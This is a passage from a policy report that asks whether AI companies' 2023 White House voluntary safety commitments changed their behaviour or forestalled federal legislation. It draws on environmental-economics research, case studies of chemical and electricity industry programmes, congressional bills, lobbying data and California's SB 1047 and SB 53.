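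Some companies were already keeping some of the promises when they signed, and the academic study contains further examples. It gave Meta two points for helping with major social problems, based on a climate research partnership and a free course, both documented in 2022. It gave Salesforce a point for protecting children, based on a role in a task force documented in 2019. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI all passed the test on outside red-teaming by taking part in the DEF CON contest in August 2023, a month before they signed. These activities are reasonable evidence that the companies were doing what the text asked, but they cannot be an effect of signing.

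Later actions are more likely to have resulted from the commitments, but by then the companies had made other promises that could also explain them. Nine of the 16 signatories also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which cover some of the same ground. Anthropic's web page matches single actions to several sets of commitments. Wang and colleagues noted that the Frontier Model Forum had published technical reports partly to help its members comply with voluntary commitments. Promises therefore seem to have led to some work inside the companies, though the forum's reports dealt mainly with the Seoul commitments.

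The agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic are perhaps the most substantial change. They gave the government access it had lacked when the two companies signed the commitments, and they match the promise to work towards sharing information with governments. But all 16 companies had made that promise, and the researchers found only these two sharing non-public information through a lasting arrangement, so the promise alone cannot explain why they went further.

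The four signatories in the 2026 safety index all ranked above the five companies that never signed, which were xAI, the French company Mistral and three Chinese developers. Signing could explain the gap, but companies that already took safety seriously were also more likely to sign, and the White House was dealing mainly with American firms.

The transparency index gives a different ranking. Writer and AI21 Labs, neither of which signed, came second and third in 2025, far ahead of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than the rest, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all belong to that group. A likely reason is that business customers ask for documentation before they buy. The type of customer a company had seems to have affected its disclosure more than whether it had signed the commitments.

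## Why a voluntary agreement can reduce the pressure for a law

The 2023 commitments may have changed little inside some of the companies that signed them, but a promise can also affect politics outside a company. If voters, campaigners and legislators believe an industry is already dealing with a problem, they may press less hard for a law. This report uses "forestalling" to mean acting voluntarily in a way that makes a binding rule less likely or weaker.

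Most of the research on forestalling concerns pollution, because governments have signed so many voluntary agreements with polluters. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) cites counts of more than 300 in the European Union and around 200 in the United States. Pollution is also easier to study than AI safety, since researchers can measure a company's emissions before and after it signs.

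### How the exchange works

The process starts with a regulatory threat, which is how likely companies think the government is to impose a binding rule if they do nothing. An accident or an alarming new technology can raise that threat. Companies respond by offering a promise that would cost them less than the rule. Officials have a reason to accept because they can announce a promise within weeks, while a law needs a legislative majority. Some people who wanted action are then satisfied or turn to other causes, so legislators hear less about the problem and a law becomes less likely.

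A voluntary agreement can reduce the pressure for a law even when companies and regulators act in good faith. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) describes gains for both. Companies can reduce the burden of regulation, learn new methods before their competitors do and advertise their good behaviour to customers. Regulators can protect the environment with less conflict and expense than by issuing orders.

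Industry and government sometimes make this exchange fairly openly. In 1995 Germany's main industry associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005. In return, the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax, as Delmas and Montes-Sancho recount.

Companies also have reasons to improve that are unrelated to a threatened law. The economist Thomas Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case cutting it also cuts costs. A voluntary programme is therefore not proof that companies forestalled a law. Anyone who alleges this has to show that the companies feared a law and that the programme made one less likely.

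### Stronger threats and stronger promises

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this kind of bargain in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator negotiates with a company over how much it will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a law with some probability. An agreement can be cheaper than a law because the company chooses how to make the cuts and the government has less to administer. Segerson and Miceli found that when only one company is involved, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature.

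How much pollution the company cuts under that agreement depends on how likely a law is. The company will accept demanding terms to avoid a likely law, but will offer little if a law is unlikely. The regulator then has a reason to accept the weak offer, because it would otherwise probably get nothing. A strong enough threat of a law can produce the amount of cleanup that is best for society, although Segerson and Miceli did not find that it always would.

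Supporters of the AI commitments can use this model to argue that a negotiated promise may be as good as a law, and cheaper. Critics can use it to answer that a divided Congress posed little threat of legislation in 2023, so the companies had less reason to offer demanding terms.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered a different kind of programme, in which the government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier research treated these programmes as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. Lyon suggested that they might instead be weak tools governments use when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. In that case, the programme would not displace a stronger policy, because no stronger policy was available.

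It is hard to prove that a voluntary agreement forestalled a law. A government that gives up a possible law in exchange for a weak promise ends up with only the promise, but so does a government that never had the votes to pass the law. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to estimate how likely the law was before the companies made their promise.

Adding more companies also creates a free-rider problem. If a promise prevents a law, every company in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing. Each company would therefore prefer the others to bear the cost, and Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. Free riding is easier to control in a small group, where members notice who is not contributing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were a small group by the standards of most industries.

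### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a law would cost an industry $2 billion and has a 30% chance of passing. The industry can make a pledge that costs $100 million and reduces the law's chance of passing to 15%. The law would be worth 10 units to the public. The pledge would be worth 1 unit, but only if no law replaces it.

| | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
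|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law | 30% | 15% |
| Industry's expected cost | 0.30 × $2 billion = $600 million | $100 million + 0.15 × $2 billion = $400 million |
| Public's expected benefit | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 units | 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.35 units |

The industry saves $200 million on average, and the public loses 0.65 units, more than a fifth of what it could have expected, even though the industry keeps its promise in full.

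Imagining 100 versions of the future helps show where the loss comes from. In 15 of them, the law passes with or without the pledge, so the pledge makes no difference. In 70, the law would never have passed, and the public gains 1 unit from the pledge. In the other 15, the pledge prevents the law, and the public gets 1 unit instead of 10, a loss of 9. The gains add up to 70 units and the losses to 135. The overall loss is hard to notice because the pledge is better than nothing in most of these futures.

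The public breaks even if the pledge is worth about 1.76 units, because 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1.76 comes to 3.0. A pledge worth only 1 unit would also be enough if the law's chance of passing stayed at or above about 22%.

The industry could afford the better pledge. If cost rises in proportion to value, a pledge worth 1.76 units would cost about $176 million and bring the industry's expected cost to $476 million, still well below $600 million. Both sides could then be at least as well off as without a pledge, much as Segerson and Miceli found. But if the cheaper pledge reduces the chance of a law just as much, the industry has no financial reason to offer the better one.

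How likely the law was before the pledge also matters. The industry would pay up to $300 million for a pledge that cut the chance of a law from 30% to 15%, but no more than $100 million for one that cut it from 10% to 5%.

Supporters of voluntary agreements can fairly object that, in futures where a law eventually passes, the example doesn't count what the pledge achieves before the law takes effect. A pledge can begin almost at once, while a law may take years to pass and longer to put into practice. But with the pledge in place, a law passes in only 15 of the 100 futures, so the early benefit would have to be worth about 4.3 units in each of those to make up the public's loss. That is unlikely, since the pledge is worth only 1 unit even when no law ever replaces it.

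A pledge can also serve as a trial. Officials can see which requirements companies find workable and which are too vague to check, then write a better law. Because the pledge halves the chance of a law passing, the improved law would have to be worth about 14.3 units instead of 10 for this benefit alone to make up the public's loss. The experience is far more valuable if the pledge does not make a law less likely. If the chance stayed at 30%, the public could expect 3.7 units.

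The industry's expected cost would then be $700 million, more than if it had made no pledge. A company that cared only about that figure would not sign. It might still sign to improve its reputation, to put pressure on less careful competitors or to influence what the law eventually required. If the trial led legislators to choose a version that cost the industry less than about $1.67 billion, the pledge would pay for itself without making a law any less likely. A voluntary agreement can therefore lead to a law that companies willingly help to write, though they will want a say in what it requires.

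### When forestalling leaves the public no worse off

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, reached a more favourable result with a model in which consumers can decide whether to campaign for regulation. Organising a campaign takes resources, so companies can deter one by restraining themselves first.

This may do consumers no harm, as a second set of invented numbers shows. Suppose that consumers are certain to win a law worth 3 units if they campaign, but lose 1 unit by campaigning, which leaves them with 2. If companies voluntarily provide 1.5 units, a campaign would add another 1.5, which is more than consumers would lose by campaigning, so they campaign. If companies provide 2.1 units, a campaign would add only 0.9, so consumers don't campaign. They keep the 2.1 units, slightly more than the 2 they would have had after a campaign.

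Any promise generous enough to stop a company's opponents from campaigning for a law must leave them at least as well off as campaigning would, because they could have chosen to campaign. The companies therefore succeed by making their opponents better off. Maxwell and colleagues contrast this with the usual theory of market entry, in which a company keeps a competitor out by making entry less rewarding.

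This reasoning holds only if consumers know what the promise is worth, and if the people who decide whether to campaign would themselves benefit from the law or share the interests of those who would. Companies must also be unable to withdraw their concessions once the threat of a law has passed. A manufacturer that has rebuilt its plant to pollute less cannot cheaply reverse the work, but an AI company can rewrite a testing policy at almost no cost. Several laboratories later weakened their pledges to pause development in this way.

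In the first example, the public lost because the law's chance of passing fell by more than the pledge justified. Well-informed consumers who controlled the decision would not have allowed this. It can happen if the public overrates a pledge or if legislators lose interest before the public does.

Maxwell and colleagues also examined American data on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases when membership rose. This is good evidence for the first half of the theory, that companies respond to a threat, but not for the second half, that their response then prevents a law.

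Other economists disagree about how often the public gains. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of a law depends on a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters. The model always produces an agreement that improves overall welfare and is more efficient than the pollution limit the law would have imposed. But Hansen (1997) could not rule out agreements that raised companies' costs and reduced social welfare. He found that such agreements were less likely, though still possible, if the legislature had an effective veto, but Congress had no vote on the 2023 commitments.

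### How voters, activists and officials react

Researchers can test whether pledges reduce the demand for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz used experiments to measure how voters, activists and government officials, who can all press for environmental rules, responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The Audubon conservation society helped them with the study of activists.

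Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The results for activists and officials are more striking, because activists follow the subject closely and might be expected to recognise a weak promise, and officials help decide whether a rule goes ahead. If a modest programme had swayed only voters with little interest in the subject, campaigners could have kept pressing for regulation without them.

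The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Malhotra and colleagues saw this as a limit on forestalling as a strategy, since an industry with prominent holdouts benefits less. A later article, *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, distinguishes between depth, which is how far companies commit themselves, and breadth, which is how much of the industry joins in. On this view, even a shallow promise can reduce support for a law if it is broad enough.

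The 2023 commitments were broad, at least among frontier developers, but fairly shallow. If people think about AI as they think about pollution, this combination was well suited to reducing demand for a law. But that is a large assumption, because people have decades of experience with environmental rules, while many were considering AI regulation for the first time in 2023.

An experiment also differs from a real campaign, where critics may respond to a company's announcement at once, as they did in July 2023. The greenwashing article examines whether public support for regulation changes when someone denounces a shallow measure as greenwashing, an attempt to look more environmentally responsible than one is.

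Pledges might instead increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe two possible reactions when companies adopt a contested practice such as selling only cage-free eggs. People may decide that companies are already dealing with the problem and a law is unnecessary, or they may become more willing to support a law that makes the practice compulsory. The second reaction would make sense if the companies showed that the practice was affordable. It would also help explain how a pledge could serve as a bridge to a law, since legislators find it easier to require what leading companies already do.

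### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care after the deadly 1984 accident at Bhopal, India. Its trade association started the programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Members promised to follow common codes of practice on health, safety and the environment.

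King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found no evidence that members of the programme improved their environmental performance faster than other chemical companies. The result supported critics, who had expected companies to exploit a programme that could not punish them, over supporters, who had expected shared codes and pressure from other members to make good environmental practice routine. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

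Lenox discusses three problems that help explain this result. The first is adverse selection, in which a company with a bad record may have the most to gain from joining because membership lets it share the reputation of better companies. The second is moral hazard, in which a company can relax after joining because outsiders judge the group as a whole. The third is free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's improved image without contributing to it. All three arise because a chemical accident at one company damages the reputation of the rest. The industry therefore has a good reason to regulate itself, but each company also has a reason to leave the expense to others.

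A similar logic could apply to AI. A disaster involving one company's model would probably lead to regulation of every developer, so each has an interest in its competitors' safety. But the 2023 commitments gave the signatories no way to make one another act safely.

Members of Responsible Care could still point to falling pollution. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, but credited this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. By that account, the programme added little to reductions that would have happened anyway. Someone who only compared members' pollution before and after they joined could easily have mistaken the general trend for an effect of the programme.

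The industry's reply to the research is a point in favour of voluntary programmes. It told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and introduced a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. A weak programme can therefore lead to a stronger one if outsiders can measure the results and members have a reason to care about them.

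King also described three features that the more effective programmes share. Pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation keeps members compliant. An impartial evaluator, often a third party, checks whether they comply, and members have a forum in which to negotiate new rules as circumstances change. This supports the view that voluntary promises work best alongside a credible threat of law. However, a programme that makes a law less likely also weakens one of the pressures on its members to comply.

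### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge programme

American electricity companies faced the prospect of a more definite law in the 1990s. In 1993 President Clinton committed the country to bringing greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering a system of tradable emission credits. Burning fossil fuels to generate electricity produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. The industry's associations and the Department of Energy responded with a voluntary programme called Climate Challenge.

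Forestalling legislation or regulation was an open aim of the programme. The department said on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Tom Kuhn, the president of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said the industry would continue its voluntary programmes "while opposing government and international mandates". Both statements appear in the study by Delmas and Montes-Sancho.

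The programme was stricter than the 2023 AI commitments in several respects. Each utility set a target for 2000, reported on its progress every year and met officials periodically to discuss it. But the department imposed no penalty on utilities that missed their targets, and utilities could leave at any time. By the end of the programme, utilities had signed 124 agreements, covering about 60% of the industry's 1990 output and carbon emissions.

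Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 joined at a ceremony in March 1995 that Vice President Al Gore attended, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Utilities that chose to join might have cut their emissions anyway, so the researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, based on factors such as its size, political surroundings and earlier spending on pollution controls. They then tested whether those estimates helped to explain each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, after allowing for differences in fuel, plant age and other factors.

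Participants as a whole reduced their emissions by an estimated 1.6% relative to non-participants, which was not statistically significant. The estimated reduction for early joiners was 14.1%, which was significant. Late joiners showed no significant reduction relative to utilities that had stayed out.

The early joiners were also under more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress more often voted for environmental measures, and they spent more on proceedings before regulators. They were more likely to belong to the Edison Electric Institute and to be among the largest sellers of electricity in their states. This fits Segerson and Miceli's prediction that a stronger threat produces a more substantial promise, and is some of the best evidence that voluntary agreements can work while the threat lasts.

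But the early joiners had also invested more in controlling air pollution before they joined, and the department had suggested that reductions under the programme might count as credit if emission limits later became compulsory. They therefore had less left to do and more to gain from recording their reductions. The statistical method allows for some of these differences, but it cannot fully separate the effect of pressure from the effect of a head start.

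Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than early joiners or the utilities that never joined. But by signing, a utility could avoid being criticized for staying out of Climate Challenge, whatever it did afterwards. Nine months after the ceremony, the nonprofit Council on Economic Priorities put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

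The government's publicity may have made this easier. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had committed to reducing, avoiding or absorbing more than 44 million tonnes of carbon by 2000, almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged at the 1992 Earth Summit. The figure was based on utilities' promises, and their actual results would not be known for years. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that a utility joining after such an announcement could have assumed that the programme was already a success and that nobody would miss its contribution.

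The early joiners had reasons to tolerate members that did little. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho, they may have needed those members to keep the programme going, and leaving in protest would have drawn attention to its failings. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest another reason. If a voluntary programme reduces the demand for regulation most when the whole industry belongs to it, even a member that does nothing is useful to the others.

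Climate Challenge also shows why officials should judge a voluntary programme by its results rather than its number of participants. Utilities continued to join after 1995, but these late sign-ups produced no measurable further reduction in emissions.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho did not try to establish whether Climate Challenge helped to prevent a climate law. That would have required separating the program's influence from any lobbying by the utilities and from other political changes that reduced the threat of a law in the same years.

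## Whether the commitments took the place of federal legislation

The 2023 commitments raise the same difficulty as Climate Challenge. Congress has not passed a general AI law, which could be because the commitments forestalled one or because Congress was never likely to pass one. Ee and O'Brien wrote soon after the first signing that the commitments might prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

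### What each explanation predicts

If the commitments forestalled a law, we would expect a binding bill to have had a real chance of passing before July 2023 and a smaller chance afterwards. We would also expect some legislators to have pushed less for a law and given the companies' promises as a reason, and opponents of regulation to have cited the promises when arguing against a bill. Bills that would bind AI developers should also have fared worse than bills that only funded research, because the commitments gave Congress no reason to abandon research funding.

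If the commitments were a temporary step toward federal legislation, one would expect officials to have kept asking for a law and legislators to have borrowed from the commitments' text. One would also expect signatories to have accepted as law roughly what they had already promised, and a law to have eventually replaced the commitments.

A third possibility is that Congress was deadlocked and the commitments made little difference. If so, AI bills that imposed few requirements should have failed along with demanding ones, as should bills on related subjects where the White House had obtained no commitments.

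More than one of these can be true. The same text could give one legislator a first draft and another an excuse to wait.

### What officials said the commitments were for

The Biden administration consistently described the commitments as a step towards legislation. It wrote in the preamble to the July 2023 text, reproduced in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, that AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". In September it called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Unlike Germany's government in 1995, it never publicly offered to give up a law in exchange for the companies' promises.

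The Biden administration did not push very hard for AI legislation. It never published a general AI bill. In his State of the Union address in March 2024, Biden asked Congress to ban AI voice impersonation and to protect children's privacy online, but did not ask it to make the commitments binding. The administration may have thought the commitments were enough, or it may have doubted that Congress would pass a bill.

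### The federal bills and where they stopped

Members of Congress introduced scores of AI bills in 2023 and 2024. The table lists the main proposals on general-purpose or high-risk AI, all of which lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

| Proposal | What it would have done | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (July 2023) | Given researchers shared computing power and data | Approved by a Senate committee in July 2024; no vote in the full Senate |
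| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September 2023) | Required developers of advanced models to obtain a licence from an independent body | Never introduced as a bill in that Congress |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (September 2023) | Required companies to assess the effects of automated decisions on matters such as housing and credit | No committee vote |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (November 2023) | Required reports on high-impact systems, and self-certification for the riskiest | Approved by the same Senate committee in July 2024; no vote in the full Senate |
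| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (December 2023) | Required developers to publish information on training data and limitations, under FTC rules | No committee vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (April 2024) | Written the US AI Safety Institute into law and supported voluntary standards | Approved by the same Senate committee in July 2024; no vote in the full Senate |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Set up a federal office to guard against severe risks from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons | Introduced about two weeks before Congress ended |

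The pattern does not fit well with the idea that the commitments forestalled legislation. The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which contained binding duties, advanced as far as two bills that had no such duties. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it a year after the first companies signed the commitments, so its members evidently did not think the commitments had made a law unnecessary.

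Congress also failed to pass the bills that the industry preferred. In an August 2024 letter to a California senator, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Congress had "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that it supported: the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and a bill to fund AI education. None would have restricted what OpenAI could build or release, and none became law. The commitments can hardly explain these failures, since the signatories wanted the bills to pass.

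There is also little evidence that the commitments served as a bridge to legislation. Several of the bills overlapped with the commitments, particularly on public reporting, but none would simply have made the eight promises compulsory. Schumer had presented the Senate's AI forums as preparation for legislation, but they ended in a roadmap without a bill.

### Lobbying

Companies lobbied more on AI in 2023, which suggests they did not believe their promises had removed the threat of a law. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, an analysis of House of Representatives disclosures by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 566 organisations lobbying on AI-related issues in 2023, up from 272 in 2022. Corporations and business-aligned trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists. The number of lobbyists who reported lobbying the White House on these issues rose from 323 in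 the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, while the administration negotiated the commitments and wrote its executive order.

Public Citizen defined AI lobbying broadly enough to include driverless cars and facial recognition, and technology companies hired only about a fifth of the lobbyists. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reported that OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 458 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major* reported that OpenSecrets counted 774 in 2025.

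OpenAI first lobbied the federal government in 2023, the year it signed the commitments. The table's figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending come from the same article on 2024, Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
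| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.7 million | $560,000 | $1 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $360,000 | $1.6 million |

These sums are still small next to the $7.1 million Meta spent on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, though Meta also lobbies on many issues other than AI. Across all industries, Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

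Disclosure forms record the subject of the lobbying and its cost, but generally not what the lobbyist asked for. A company might be opposing a safety rule, seeking a defence contract or supporting regulation, as Anthropic did at times. The increase does suggest that, after signing the commitments, companies thought federal decisions about AI were still open.

In September 2024, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists regarded the industry's lobbying campaign as a success, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman who had introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, said lobbyists' constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done". Lobbyists have an interest in taking credit for a bill's failure, and Congress fails to pass most bills even without lobbying against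 them. But if industry did stop a law, it is at least as plausible that it did so through ordinary lobbying as through the commitments.

### What AI policy experts told Wei and colleagues

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who worked on AI policy how companies were influencing it. They were looking for regulatory capture, which they defined as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad policies that industry did not influence and good policies that it successfully lobbied for.

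The lead researcher conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Thirteen were with people in American government, research and civil society, and four were with people at European or British organisations. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. Each interviewee saw a table of possible methods of influence, could add to it, and said which methods mattered most in AI policy. Two other team members then independently classified the answers.

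Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other method. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Wei and colleagues gave the White House commitments and Anthropic's safety policy as examples of agenda-setting. Interviewees worried that such announcements "essentially set the agenda for regulation", in the words of a think-tank executive. Another interviewee thought companies used them to persuade policymakers that the companies were already being thoughtful.

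Even if the commitments do not stop a bill, they may weaken it, because legislators who start from what companies have already agreed to do may require little more. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. One of the two congressional interviewees suggested that large companies might want a law that codified their existing practices, because it would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

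However, most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that it had. They also wrote that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

The study has clear limits as evidence about the commitments. Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through referrals and convenience, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Only two interviews were with people who had worked in Congress. Showing interviewees a list of methods may have prompted them to mention ones they would not have thought of. Agenda-setting was raised as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that count does not measure how much it changed any decision. The interviews also took place before most of the bills in the table stopped advancing.

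### How signatories responded to California's bills

California's legislature voted twice on whether to make such promises binding, while Congress never did. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and be able to shut it down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described the bill as a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal law.

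Wiener presented the bill as a way to make companies keep their promises. According to GovTech, he said that they had signed a White House pledge and that "It can't just be opaque voluntary compliance". Several signatories disagreed. The table draws on the companies' letters, CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) and Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

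| Signatory | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then found that benefits "likely outweigh" costs | The burden was manageable, and Congress might not act in time |
| OpenAI | Opposed | National security is a federal matter, and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI |
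| Meta | Expressed serious concerns | Developers would stop releasing open models for fear of liability |
| IBM | Opposed | Not given in these sources |

Transformer also found that Amazon, Apple and Microsoft belonged to trade groups lobbying against the bill, though membership does not prove that a company agreed with its trade group.

OpenAI argued in its letter that the state should leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government, and it listed the commitments among the federal efforts already under way. It mistakenly described them as part of Biden's executive order, which came three months later. It also said they had "reinforced our existing practices", which supports the view that OpenAI had to do little new to meet them.

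Trade groups made the argument more directly. In *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), a note to legislators from the California Chamber of Commerce, business groups argued for a national approach and said many of their members had signed the White House commitments for this reason. After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They rejected Wiener's argument that Congress was failing to act, saying that federal authorities "are taking action", and again cited their members' support for the commitments.

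Opponents of the bill told the people deciding on it that the voluntary commitments, which carried no penalties, were a reason not to pass it. This is what we would expect to see if the commitments forestalled legislation, but the argument may not have persuaded anyone. Both chambers passed the bill, and Transformer cited polls suggesting that 77% of Californians supported it. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September 2024 without mentioning the commitments. He objected that the bill covered models because of their size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He did cite the federal AI Safety Institute's work on guidance, and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted "especially absent federal action by Congress". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also opposed the bill without citing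 the commitments, because she thought the science of testing was too immature (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Signatories could oppose SB 1047 without contradicting their commitments because the bill went well beyond them, for example by requiring outside audits and making cloud providers check their customers' identities. In May, a coalition of business groups had complained in a letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024) that an earlier version was more far-reaching than any voluntary commitment. Anthropic (2024), however, thought the amended bill would correct a weakness of voluntary policies, under which nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans or test results.

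SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2025, was closer to what companies had already agreed to do. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Those commitments went beyond the 2023 text, since the idea of a published safety framework came mainly from companies' later policies and the promises made in Seoul in 2024.

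Anthropic supported SB 53. The opponents and critics that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) named in its summary were all trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. By then, legislators had made large concessions, removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million. OpenAI changed its approach from the previous year and wrote to Newsom in August 2025, proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant with its binding law if the developer had signed a voluntary agreement, either the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

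Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law is the best evidence that voluntary promises could lead to legislation. It made companies' existing practices compulsory, and at least one signatory campaigned for that change. But it is a state law, not a federal one, and its duties were light enough to bear out the fear, expressed by people Wei and colleagues interviewed, that companies' own practices would set the terms of regulation.

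### The case that Congress was deadlocked anyway

Anthropic and Senator Scott Wiener had disagreed about parts of SB 1047, but both doubted that Congress would act quickly. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that catastrophic risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but feared that congressional action "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". After the veto, Wiener said that Congress suffered from "continuing paralysis" over technology, according to his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

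Congress's record on privacy and children's online safety suggests that it might not have regulated AI even without the voluntary commitments. Americans have complained about the handling of their data for decades, yet the country still has no general federal privacy law. A House committee approved a bill to create one by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but it never reached the full House, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override stronger state laws. Another attempt failed in 2024, when House leaders cancelled a committee vote. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it.

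Congress could not finish a privacy law after years of work and a nearly unanimous committee vote, so it was unlikely to pass a first general AI law within two years. In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed the commitments, the House spent three weeks without a speaker and could pass almost nothing.

The industry may still bear some responsibility for the deadlock, because technology companies had also lobbied on privacy, and lobbying is one cause of deadlock. Privacy is also an imperfect comparison because advertisers had offered voluntary codes on online tracking for years, and one could argue that those codes forestalled legislation too. The privacy case still shows that Congress could fail to legislate without the 2023 commitments.

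The less likely a binding AI law was to pass, the less harm the commitments could have done by displacing it. If such a law had a 5% chance of passing in mid-2023, the commitments could have reduced that chance by at most five percentage points.

### Intimate images and the Take It Down Act

Congress did pass a law on one harm that AI had made worse. On 12 September 2024 the White House announced voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing real or AI-generated intimate pictures of people without their consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had signed the 2023 commitments, promised among other things to remove nude images from training data where appropriate. On 19 May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures without consent, whether real or AI-generated. The act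 also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The FTC enforces the removal rule.

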